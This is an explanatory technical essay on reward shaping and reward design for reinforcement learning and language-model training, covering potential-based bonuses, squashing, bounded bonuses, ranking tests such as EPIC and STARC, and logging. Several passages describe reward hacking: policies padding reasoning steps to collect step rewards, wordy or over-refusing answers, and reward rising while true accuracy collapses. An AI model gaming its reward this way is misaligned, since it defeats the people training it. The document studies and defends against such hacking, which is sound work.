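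Jenner and colleagues show that if all endless routes from the same state earn the same total bonus, then the bonus comes from a potential. Any other bonus must therefore give different totals to two endless routes from some state. Suppose it gives the first route 3 more than the second, while the original reward gives the second route 2 more than the first. If the agent can choose between them, the bonus reverses its choice. Only a bonus that comes from a potential is guaranteed to avoid this for every possible reward and environment.

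Jenner and colleagues prove that the converse still holds when the designer knows which moves are possible, provided that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions can lead to each. Without that condition, a bonus may depend on something the agent can't control, such as a coin toss, and so might not affect any decision.

For a single task, many other bonuses are safe. If the best action beats the alternatives by 5, a bonus of 1 for a worse action doesn't change which action is best. Skalse and colleagues' test for optimal policies allows such bonuses, but to choose one safely, a designer has to know how much better the best actions are, and a designer who knew that would probably not need a bonus.

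### Squash first, then shape

Applying a sigmoid to the sum of reward and bonus stops the bonuses from cancelling. Suppose a robot climbs towards a goal four steps away, with γ = 1 and a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. Each step up earns a bonus of 1. From the last step before the goal, the robot can also slide back to the start, which earns a bonus of −3. Without the sigmoid, the bonuses for three steps up and a slide add up to 0, as they should.

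If we now apply the shifted sigmoid, σ(x) − ½, to the total reward at each step, a step up gives 0.231 and the slide gives −0.453, so a lap gives 3 × 0.231 − 0.453 = 0.24. The sigmoid shrinks the single large loss proportionally more than the three small gains. The squashed reward for reaching the goal can't exceed 0.5, so two laps are worth almost as much as the goal. Clipping each reward to between −1 and 1 is worse, since a lap then gives 3 − 1 = 2.

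If the designer squashes the original reward first and adds the bonus afterwards, the bonuses cancel as before. Policies are then ranked as they would be under the squashed reward alone, so any distortion from the squashing remains, but the shaping adds none.

A sigmoid inside the potential is also safe, because the proof allows any function of the state. With Φ = σ(2.5 − d), where d is the distance to the goal, the three steps up give bonuses of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.20, and the slide gives −0.64. The sigmoid keeps every potential between 0 and 1, which limits the size of any one bonus. Far from the sigmoid's centre, the potential hardly changes, so the bonuses give the robot little guidance there, though they still create no false incentive.

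Standard training programs can reintroduce the problem even when the design is correct, because many of them clip or normalise the total reward. Dividing every reward by the same constant is harmless, but subtracting a running mean can change the best policy when episodes differ in length. Replay buffers, which store old experience for reuse, create another risk if the potential changes during training, because bonuses stored under the old potential no longer cancel against new ones. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) treats normalisation and replay buffers as conditions that determine whether a guarantee still holds in a modern training system. A designer should therefore test the cancellation on the rewards that reach the learning algorithm, not on those the environment produces.

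### How much can a small bonus cost?

Some useful bonuses, such as a reward for varied vocabulary, are hard to express as a potential. Capping their size still limits the harm they can do by rewarding the wrong behaviour.

Let J(π) be the expected original return of a policy π, and B(π) its expected total bonus. Suppose the total bonus in any episode lies between 0 and b. If π* is the best policy for the original reward and π′ the best for the shaped reward, then π′ does at least as well as π* on the shaped reward:

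J(π′) + B(π′) ≥ J(π*) + B(π*).

Rearranging this gives

J(π*) − J(π′) ≤ B(π′) − B(π*) ≤ b.

So a policy that is optimal for the shaped reward has an original expected return at most b below the best possible. If training ends with a shaped return ε below the optimum, the gap is at most b + ε. These bounds can't be tightened in general, because a policy that collects the whole bonus can have the highest shaped return even if its original return is almost b below the best.

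The limit has to apply to the total bonus over an episode. If the designer only limits the bonus at each step to c, the agent can earn up to cT in bonuses over T steps, or up to c/(1 − γ) in a discounted task of any length. Even a bonus of 0.01 per step can add up to 10 over 1,000 undiscounted steps, so an agent that never reaches the goal can earn as much as a goal reward of 10.

A squashing function can limit the total bonus over an episode, rather than just the bonus at each step. The program keeps a running total C of the raw bonuses, none of them negative, and at each step adds only the increase in b·tanh(C) to the reward. The added bonuses can never total more than b, however long the episode lasts. Any network that predicts returns then needs C as an input, because the next bonus depends on how much the agent has already collected.

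The bound is in units of the original return, so a designer has to translate it into behaviour. If a crash lowers the return by 100 and b = 1, the bonus can outweigh at most one extra crash per 100 episodes, other things being equal. If the designer has squashed the original return so that a crash lowers it by only 0.5, the same bonus can outweigh a crash in every episode. The bound also applies only to the combined return, so the safety component can fall by more than b if another component rises at the same time.

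The bound is less useful under GRPO, because a small b doesn't make the updates small when the answers in a group differ only in their bonuses.

### Rewards for each step of reasoning

A single reward at the end of an answer gives little information about which step went wrong. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Yang and colleagues describe training such models on labels that people give to every step, or on automatic estimates made by completing the solution from each step and checking the outcomes.

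Adding up the step scores repeats the mistake from the bicycle example. If a correct but unnecessary step scores 0.95, the policy can gain 0.95 each time it adds one. Four hypothetical solutions to the same problem show the effect of this and of several remedies. Each step's score is between 0 and 1, and a correct final answer adds 1 to the reward.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Clipped | Difference | Minimum | Potential |
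|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, right | four at 0.9 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1 |
| Padded, wrong | ten at 0.95 | 9.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Long and hard, right | one at 0.95, nine at 0.7 | 8.25 | −0.8 | 1.95 | 1.70 | 1 |
| Guess, wrong | one at 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The sum ranks the padded wrong solution first. Every other rule removes the reward for padding, but most of them create a different preference.

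Clipping here means subtracting a threshold of 0.9 from each score and setting any positive result to 0. Extra good steps then add nothing, but each doubtful step still lowers the total, so a solution to a hard problem that needs nine uncertain steps scores below a guess. The total has an upper limit but no lower limit. The designer can reduce the weight of the penalties, but for any fixed weight, a solution with enough uncertain steps will still score below a guess.

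The difference rule rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, except the last step, which keeps its full score. These rewards add up to the first step's score. Padding in the middle therefore adds nothing, and since the total lies between 0 and 1, no wrong answer can overtake a right one. But a model could raise the total by opening with something obviously true, such as a restatement of the question, which is why the long solution scores slightly higher than the short one. If the algorithm credits each step only with the rewards from that step onwards, the rule still gives guidance at every step, because those rewards add up to the step's own score.

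Using the minimum step score, which Yang and colleagues credit with reducing reward hacking, also keeps the total between 0 and 1. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so padding doesn't increase the reward. But if the process reward model scores one step far too low, that score becomes the score for the whole solution. The model being trained can reduce that risk by writing fewer steps.

Using a potential Φ avoids all these preferences. The natural choice for Φ is the estimated chance that the partial solution will lead to a correct answer, which the automatic labels are meant to measure. Each step earns the change in that chance, so a true but useless remark earns about 0. If the estimate is 0.9 just before the end, a correct answer earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 at the last step and a wrong one earns −0.9. The table omits the constant −Φ(prompt), which is the same for all four solutions.

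But over a whole answer, the bonus adds up to only that constant. GRPO in its usual form removes any such constant, so a correctly implemented potential has no effect on it. Potentials can only help an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps or tokens. If potential-based shaping changes the results of a method that uses only total rewards, the implementation violates one of the conditions.

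### A diversity bonus for correct answers

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVER, a method that rewards a language model for solving a mathematics problem in several different ways. DIVER samples eight answers to each problem and scores each answer's diversity by either how little its wording overlaps with the others or the share of its formulas that no other answer contains.

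Hu and colleagues write the bonus as a difference of diversity scores and state a theorem that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But when they add up the differences, the total is the diversity score of the finished answer. The terminal condition requires the finished answer to have a potential of 0, which would remove the bonus. Two correct answers that tied under the original reward now get different rewards if one is more unusual, so the set of optimal policies changes. The score also depends on the other seven answers, so it isn't a function of the state, as the classical proof requires it to be.

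DIVER's real protection comes from three other rules. It clips the bonus at a fixed upper limit, gives it only to correct answers, and gradually reduces its weight during training. Hu and colleagues tested the second rule by giving the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones. The answers became extremely long, because length made the bonus easier to get, and test performance fell severely. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems.

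We can work out what the condition guarantees. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus of at most b, and a wrong answer earns 0. A policy with accuracy p earns at least p and at most p(1 + b). If the best possible accuracy is p*, the best policy for the shaped reward therefore has an accuracy of at least

p*/(1 + b).

On a hard set of problems with p* = 0.2 and b = 0.1, accuracy can fall only to 0.18 when the bonus is limited to correct answers. If wrong answers could earn it too, the general bound would allow accuracy to fall to 0.1. The limit gives the most protection on hard problems, where the bonus would otherwise be much easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer.

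However, DIVER's bonus doesn't help when every answer is wrong, because it only encourages variety among correct answers the model has already found. A bonus for partial progress could still give a higher reward to whichever of eight failures came closest.

In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with both diversity scores combined averaged 43.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for a version of GRPO without the bonus. On tests outside mathematics, the averages were 58.8 and 55.2. With 32 attempts at each problem, DIVER solved 50% of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. That was 6.7 percentage points, or two problems, more than a method that keeps the model's choice of tokens from becoming too predictable during training.

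### Fading the bonus out

A designer can also use any bonus at first and remove it before training ends. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) adopted this approach in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* after finding a fault in a more elaborate earlier method. That method learned a potential during training from any advice a person gave, such as "go right or down" in a grid. It was claimed to preserve the optimal policy if the potential started at 0.

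The fault is that the current action's potential remains after the cancellation, at its current value rather than its initial value of 0. In this method the potential depends on the action as well as the state, and by then different actions have different potentials, so the remainder can change which action looks best. The original experiments didn't expose the problem because they used only good advice, which helped the agent learn faster. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer sped up learning.

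Their own method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the advice separate and steadily reduces its influence to 0. Until then, the size bound applies, so if the full bonus can total at most b, the best policy for the shaped reward at a weight of λ loses at most λb. In their experiments, PIES learned faster with good advice and still reached the optimal policy with misleading advice.

This guarantee applies to the reward at the end of training, and the policy still has to adapt to that reward. If the bonus has trained a language model to avoid good answers, the model may produce too few of them to recover. For example, if only one answer in a thousand is correct, less than 1% of groups of eight will contain a correct answer, and the other groups give GRPO no learning signal under a pass-or-fail reward. A designer should start fading out the bonus while the model still regularly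 produces the intended behaviour, and leave enough training time afterwards.

### Paying bonuses back, or checking them

Two newer approaches keep the bonus throughout training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares them on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. Agents usually need a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations to make progress in the game, but the bonus can lead some of them to take unnecessary risks near the game's skulls, a habit researchers call "dancing with skulls".

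One approach gives the agent the exploration bonus as usual, then subtracts it all at the end of the episode or after a fixed delay. The total comes to 0, so the optimal policies stay the same. This works even for complicated bonuses that depend on the agent's whole history, provided that episodes end and that no bonus depends on later actions. But because of discounting, later subtractions must be larger. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus from 1,000 steps earlier requires subtracting about 23,000 times the original amount. This may help explain why Forbes and colleagues found such methods unsuitable for long episodes. Neither this approach nor PIES did better in the game than the ordinary exploration bonus.

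Their alternative, ADOPS, checks whether the bonus would change the agent's decision. One network predicts the original reward that will follow an action, and another predicts the bonuses. Suppose the best action is worth 10 in original reward and another is worth 8. If the second action would lead to 1.9 more in bonuses than the first, it is still worse overall, so ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged. If it would lead to 5 more, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the second action is slightly worse than the first. The total bonus can therefore depend on the agent's actions, which potential-based shaping doesn't allow.

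ADOPS improved on the ordinary exploration bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. Its proof assumes that the true values of the actions are available, but in practice ADOPS uses predictions of them. Those predictions are likely to be least accurate early in training and in unfamiliar situations, where the exploration bonus has the most influence.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Guarantee for the best policy | Main condition | Main weakness |
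|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | no loss, and all policies keep their ranking | potential of 0 at every ending, same γ throughout | no effect on methods that use only totals |
| Limit b on the total bonus | loses at most b | limit covers the whole episode | a small loss may still be a serious one |
| Limit c on each step's bonus | loses at most cT in T steps | episodes have a maximum length | weak for long episodes |
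| Bonus of at most b for correct answers only | accuracy of at least p*/(1 + b) | the test for correctness is reliable | no guidance when every answer fails |
| Fading to 0 | no loss once the bonus is gone | enough training time afterwards | the policy may not recover |
| Repayment | no loss | episodes end, bonuses don't depend on later actions | very large repayments in long episodes |
| Checking each decision (ADOPS) | no loss | accurate predictions of value | predictions are poor early on |

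Bahrpeyma compares twelve families of methods in which the shaping changes during training, and finds no settled answer to how fast it can change before learning becomes unstable. This is a reason to prefer a fixed potential when the designer can write one down and the algorithm can use it. Otherwise, the conditional bonus combines well with a limit and a fading weight, as in DIVER. As b falls from 0.1 to 0.01 during training, the guaranteed share of the best possible accuracy rises from 91% to 99%. But the guarantee depends on the test for correctness, because a wrong answer that passes the test also earns the bonus.

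## Testing whether the shaped reward ranks outcomes as intended

A guarantee that a bonus or transformation preserves the original reward's ranking of outcomes holds only under certain conditions, and the original reward may itself be wrong. Designers can test the finished reward directly by comparing how it ranks outcomes with how people would rank them. This testing should start before training and continue throughout.

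### Collecting comparisons

The first step is to collect pairs of outcomes that a squashed or shaped reward could plausibly rank in the wrong order. Pairs in which one outcome is better on every component are of little use, because any rule that increases with every component ranks them correctly.

| Kind of comparison | Example | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | A against B | wrong exchange rate between components |
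| Extreme scores | safety −8, helpfulness 1 against safety −10, helpfulness 2 | saturation |
| Gamble | always B against 90% A and 10% D | wrong attitude to risk |
| Different lengths | finishing in 10 steps against loitering for 100 | incentive to delay or to end early |

Next, people who know the task rank the outcomes without seeing the rewards or the component scores, since the scores would tempt them to repeat the reward calculation. A gamble is probably easier to judge when described as a count, such as a hundred answers of which ten resemble D. At least two people should rank the same pairs, because their disagreements limit how closely any reward can match their judgements. If two people agree on 80% of pairs, a reward can match only one of them on each remaining pair, so it can match at most 90% of their judgements.

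The designer then calculates the reward for each outcome with the program that will run in training, including its number format, discount factor, clipping and bonuses. For a gamble, the designer averages the squashed rewards of the possible outcomes rather than squashing their average score. A pair is a reversal if ranking it by reward gives the opposite order from the one people chose. If the designer adjusts the weights to remove reversals, the same pairs can't test the adjusted reward, so the designer should keep some pairs unused until the design is final.

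### Rank correlation on the four answers

Kendall's rank correlation turns the number of reversals into a score between −1 and 1. Without ties, it is the number of agreements minus the number of reversals, divided by the number of pairs, which is six for four answers.

| Rule | Order | Agreements | Reversals | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | B, A, C, D | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Sum of sigmoids | A, B, D, C | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
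| Sum of log-sigmoids | A, B, C, D | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rules have the same coefficient, but the raw sum puts two acceptable answers in the wrong order, while the sigmoid sum ranks the more dangerous of two unsafe answers higher. A designer should therefore read the list of reversals as well as the coefficient.

Four answers are also a weak test. Four of the six pairs compare A or B with C or D, and every increasing rule ranks those correctly, so no such rule can score below 0.33. Only the other two pairs involve a trade-off, and random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. The sigmoid sum with a scale of 0.5 and a centre of −2.5 for safety also scores 1, although it reverses the pair with extreme scores in the first table.

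The number of comparisons needed depends on the reversal rate we want to rule out. If a reward reverses a share r of all the comparisons that matter, it passes n random ones without a reversal with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. A reward that reverses 75% of comparisons would still pass two of them 6% of the time, so passing two is weak evidence against even that rate. Ruling out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 comparisons without a reversal, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300. The comparisons must be independent. Twelve ranked outcomes produce 66 pairs, but these overlap, so they provide less evidence than 66 independent comparisons. The calculation also assumes that future outcomes resemble the sample, but training steers the policy toward outcomes with unusually high rewards.

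### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, apply a version of Kendall's correlation to whole episodes and to gambles over them. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient allows for ties:

(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of agreements and Q the number of reversals. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the people's judgments. If clipping creates one tie among six pairs and the other five are in the right order, the coefficient is 0.91, so a tie lowers the coefficient less than a reversal does.

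Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with Knox's driving example, where the reward reverses only one of six pairs, by ranking a 10% risk of crashing above staying parked. This again gives 0.67. The coefficient doesn't change if the designer multiplies all returns by a positive number or adds potential-based shaping, provided that the episodes in each pair start from the same distribution of states. They prove this for tasks that never end.

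They recommend comparing episodes that show clearly different behaviour, and they took theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In a 4-by-4 grid world where an agent needs food and water, coefficients from 12 episodes correlated strongly with coefficients from 1,200. A language model can go wrong in many more ways than that agent, so 12 answers are unlikely to be enough.

They also asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions. When the practitioners saw only the functions, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. When they also saw the coefficient, they did so 93% of the time and rated the work less demanding (1.96 against 3.19 on a seven-point scale). However, the ranking of episodes came from the task's own performance measure, which was used in place of an expert's judgment. The study shows that people can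 use an accurate ranking, but it does not test how accurate a real expert's ranking would be or how long it would take to produce.

In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Everyone saw which of two clips an expert preferred and each clip's return, and six people also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on these six people's rewards touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard error for the five was also 20 points, which is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never worked. The result is encouraging but depends on very few people.

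The same paper trains reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, which scores each pair by the tanh of the difference in returns instead of counting it as an agreement or a reversal. Since tanh is bounded, one mislabelled pair can't dominate training. Testing such a model requires comparisons that weren't used to train it.

### Measuring the risk that a reward accepts

A rank coefficient registers a badly judged gamble but doesn't measure how badly the reward judged it. A test in Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, does. The designer picks a safe outcome, a risky success and a risky failure, and finds the probability of success p at which the reward treats the gamble and the safe outcome as equal:

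G(safe) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(failure).

People then judge whether they would accept that risk. Knox and colleagues make the answer easier to judge by converting it into kilometres driven per collision. They assume that a crash happens halfway through a trip, so the distance is

(p/(1 − p) + ½) × length of a successful trip.

If trips in Knox's example are 10 km long, driving is as good as parking under the original returns when the car collides once every 55 km. Applying a sigmoid to the whole return lowers that distance to 15 km. The test also shows the effect of clipping. Knox mentions a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving. If staying parked earns 0, the car needs a million successful trips per collision to match it under the raw reward, but only one after rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1.

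None of the nine published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues tested required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even the most cautious reward would approve of a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

A designer might choose an unrealistically small crash penalty because a realistic one would teach an unskilled agent never to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy instead, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. The test should use the true value even if training starts with a smaller one.

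This is one of eight checks in the paper. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty because it includes unsafe shaping, contradicts clear human preferences, accepts the wrong risks or contains a loophole that a policy has learned to use. The other four are warnings. One is a missing component, because outcomes that differ only in what the reward leaves out receive the same reward. Another is a redundant component, such as a repair cost added to a collision penalty that already covers damage to the car.

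Trial-and-error design is also a warning sign, because a reward adjusted until the agent behaves well may suit only the algorithm or training length used to tune it. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had designed their rewards this way. Knox and colleagues accept two reasons for changing a reward after watching an agent: to adjust a separate shaping bonus, or to reflect a better understanding of which outcomes people want.

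The last warning sign is an incomplete description of the task. Of ten papers examined closely, only one gave the full reward, the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and the length of a time step. These details affect how the reward ranks outcomes. For example, if each ordinary step keeps the same reward, halving the time step doubles the reward a policy collects per second but leaves the one-off penalty for a crash unchanged.

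### EPIC and STARC

Sometimes a designer already has a trusted reward, such as the raw reward before squashing or a reward model that takes too much compute to use in training. The designer can then compare the new reward with it directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance called EPIC for this comparison. The usual alternative, training a policy and watching it, is slow and can miss faults. Suppose people prefer state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and appears to work. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst state.

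EPIC first adjusts each reward R:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here s, a and s′ are the state, action and next state of one step, and E is the average over random states and actions S, A and S′. Any potential-based bonus or constant cancels in this expression. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when ρ = 1 and 1 when ρ = −1. Positive scaling does not change ρ, so by design the distance is unaffected by potential-based shaping, constant shifts and positive scaling.

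EPIC distance ignores constants, which can hide a serious fault in tasks that end. The plain sigmoid and the sigmoid minus ½ differ by a constant, so their EPIC distance is 0 if the sample contains only steps from before the end. But in the robot example with a crash, the plain sigmoid ranks loitering first, while the sigmoid minus ½ ranks crashing first. The designer can expose this difference by adding steps after the end to the sample, each with a reward of 0.

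EPIC responds to changes in the gaps between scores, unlike Kendall's correlation. A sigmoid keeps the scores −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 in order, so Kendall's coefficient is 1. The Pearson correlation between raw and squashed scores is 0.954, which corresponds to a distance of 0.15.

Gleave and colleagues prove that if the EPIC distance between two rewards is small enough, the best policy for one does almost as well as possible under the other, provided the sample covers the steps those policies take. Rewards that are far apart by this measure can still lead to the same behaviour in a particular environment. Calculating the distance exactly requires the reward for every possible step, which is feasible only in small environments (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025).

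EPIC can also underestimate a disagreement. Suppose every move leads to heads or tails with equal probability, whatever the agent does. Two rewards both give 100 for heads and −100 for tails, but one adds 1 for going left and the other adds 1 for going right. The best action is left under the first reward and right under the second, yet with a uniform sample their EPIC distance is only 0.005, because nearly all the variation in reward comes from the coin toss. Gleave and colleagues' guarantee still holds, but the loss it allows is proportional to the size of the rewards, and here the agent can't influence most of the reward.

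*STARC* (2023) proves that every distance built like EPIC has this weakness. None of them is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. STARC distances correct this by also ignoring how a reward divides an action's average reward between its possible results. In the example, this removes the coin toss and leaves two exactly opposed rewards. A STARC distance is 0 only when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. To compute one, the designer must know how likely each action is to lead to each state, and the answer applies only to that environment.

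### Why no test is complete

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. They call a reward trivial if every policy gets the same expected return. They prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable over all stochastic policies rank those policies in exactly the same order.

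A sigmoid keeps the order of three answers that score 0, 4 and 8, but it can change how policies rank. Suppose one policy always gives the middle answer and another randomly gives either the best or the worst. Under the raw score, the two policies tie when the second gives the best answer 50% of the time. After a sigmoid, they tie at 96%. At any share in between, such as 75%, the raw reward ranks the mixed policy higher and the squashed reward ranks it lower. Two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when every policy ties with the same mixture of the best and worst answers under both.

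This argument requires a policy that can choose one of two behaviours at the start and stick to it. For policies that choose afresh at each step, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that the expected return is a sum over states and actions, in which the reward for each action in each state is multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action there. If two non-trivial rewards rank policies differently, some small change in these discounted counts raises the expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other. A policy can make that change if it can shift its probabilities in every direction.

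A finite test can't prove that a reward ranks every pair of policies correctly. If a reward passes every comparison in the test by a clear margin, a slightly different reward passes too. Unless the two rewards are equivalent, they disagree about some pair of policies, so at least one of them ranks that pair incorrectly.

The theorem has exceptions for restricted sets of policies. Over any finite set that offers a real choice of behaviour, every reward has a non-trivial, non-equivalent partner that never reverses its ranking of two policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean, where each room is worth 1. A reward that counts only the first two rooms is safe in their sense, but one that counts only the first is not, because it ranks cleaning that room above cleaning the other two, which are worth more together. Some infinite sets in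 which policies can vary only along certain lines also allow such pairs.

The theorem still applies when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because those policies can still vary a little in every direction. It may not cover the policies a neural network can express, since the network may not be able to vary every probability independently, but that doesn't make those policies safe.

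*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also argues that the definition is too strict and that a useful one needs a threshold for how low the true reward must fall. Skalse and colleagues agree that a disagreement may never matter, since training may not reach the policies concerned. They suggest counting only disagreements that reduce the true return by more than a set amount. A designer can similarly weight each reversal by how much people mind it.

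### What to log during training

Because tests before training are incomplete, the designer has to keep checking which policies training finds. The training log should record every raw reward component, the total reward that reaches the learning algorithm, and the length of episodes or answers. It should also include the worst 1% of safety scores, because averages can hide rare disasters.

For each sigmoid, the log should include the share of scores that are saturated. A score can be counted as saturated if the sigmoid's slope there is below a tenth of its maximum, which means the scaled score is more than 3.6 from the centre. High and low saturation should be counted separately, because high saturation may mean success, while low saturation usually means that a component is failing and small improvements to it would add little reward.

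The log should also include a measure of quality not used in training, such as blind human comparisons on a fixed set of prompts. The reward model's predictions can't replace this measure, since Fu and colleagues found that predicted win rates kept rising above 0.8 while actual win rates fell.

| Symptom | Likely fault | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward rises while one raw component falls | other components outweigh it | exchange rates and spreads at current scores |
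| Scores gather at the top of a sigmoid | centre too low, or no more work needed | independent quality of that property |
| Scores gather at the bottom | the policy has abandoned the component | a lower centre or a log-sigmoid |
| Average squashed score rises while average raw score falls | the curve favours the wrong risks | whether raw scores are spreading out or bunching together |
| Episodes lengthen without better results | ordinary steps or repeated bonuses pay too well | the return for loitering |
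| Episodes end sooner, with more failures | penalties for ordinary steps outweigh the cost of failing | the return for failing at once |
| All components rise while independent quality falls | reward model errors or a missing component | the highest-scoring outputs |
| Different raw scores get identical rewards | rounding or clipping | number format and limits |
| Updates stay large when all scores are saturated | rescaling within groups | the standard deviation in each group |

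A symptom can have more than one cause, so the designer should confirm the fault by calculating rewards for a few chosen outcomes before changing anything.

### Searching for outputs that fool the reward

At each evaluation, people should read the outputs with the highest rewards and those on which the reward and the independent measure differ most. Knox and colleagues describe checking a suspicious habit by making the smallest edit that removes it and recalculating the reward. If deleting a needless suggestion to consult a doctor lowers the reward, the reward is encouraging that suggestion.

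A high reward alone does not reliably show that an answer is hacked. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how well different signals separate hacked answers from ordinary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Thresholds on the reward scored between 0.58 and 0.79, while their own method scored between 0.86 and 0.91.

Beigi and colleagues train a new reward model to tell a trained model's answers from those it gave before training, then break the new model's scores down into features that people can inspect. They flag features that add an unusually large amount to the scores of known hacked answers. They tested the method on three familiar kinds of reward hacking, including wordiness and excessive refusal. Because the method needs examples of the problem, people still have to find new kinds by reading answers.

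### Setting a stopping rule in advance

Reward hacking can begin suddenly. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which true performance improved along with the reward, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. In the mathematics run where total reward rose as accuracy fell, most of the drop in accuracy happened within five training steps. Checking every hundred steps would have revealed the drop only afterwards, so the program should save the model often enough that a version from just before a drop can be restored.

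The designer should choose the stopping rule before seeing any results, because noise makes some saved versions look better than they are. With 200 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If 20 versions are equally good, the one with the highest measured win rate will on average appear almost 7 points better than it is. The designer should therefore measure the chosen version again on fresh prompts.

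With 1,000 comparisons per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 2.2 points. A reasonable rule might be to pause training when quality falls 5 points below the best version so far, repeat the measurement on fresh prompts, and return to the earlier version if the repeat confirms the drop. Safety needs a separate limit, such as a maximum share of answers below a fixed raw score, so that gains in helpfulness don't delay a pause.
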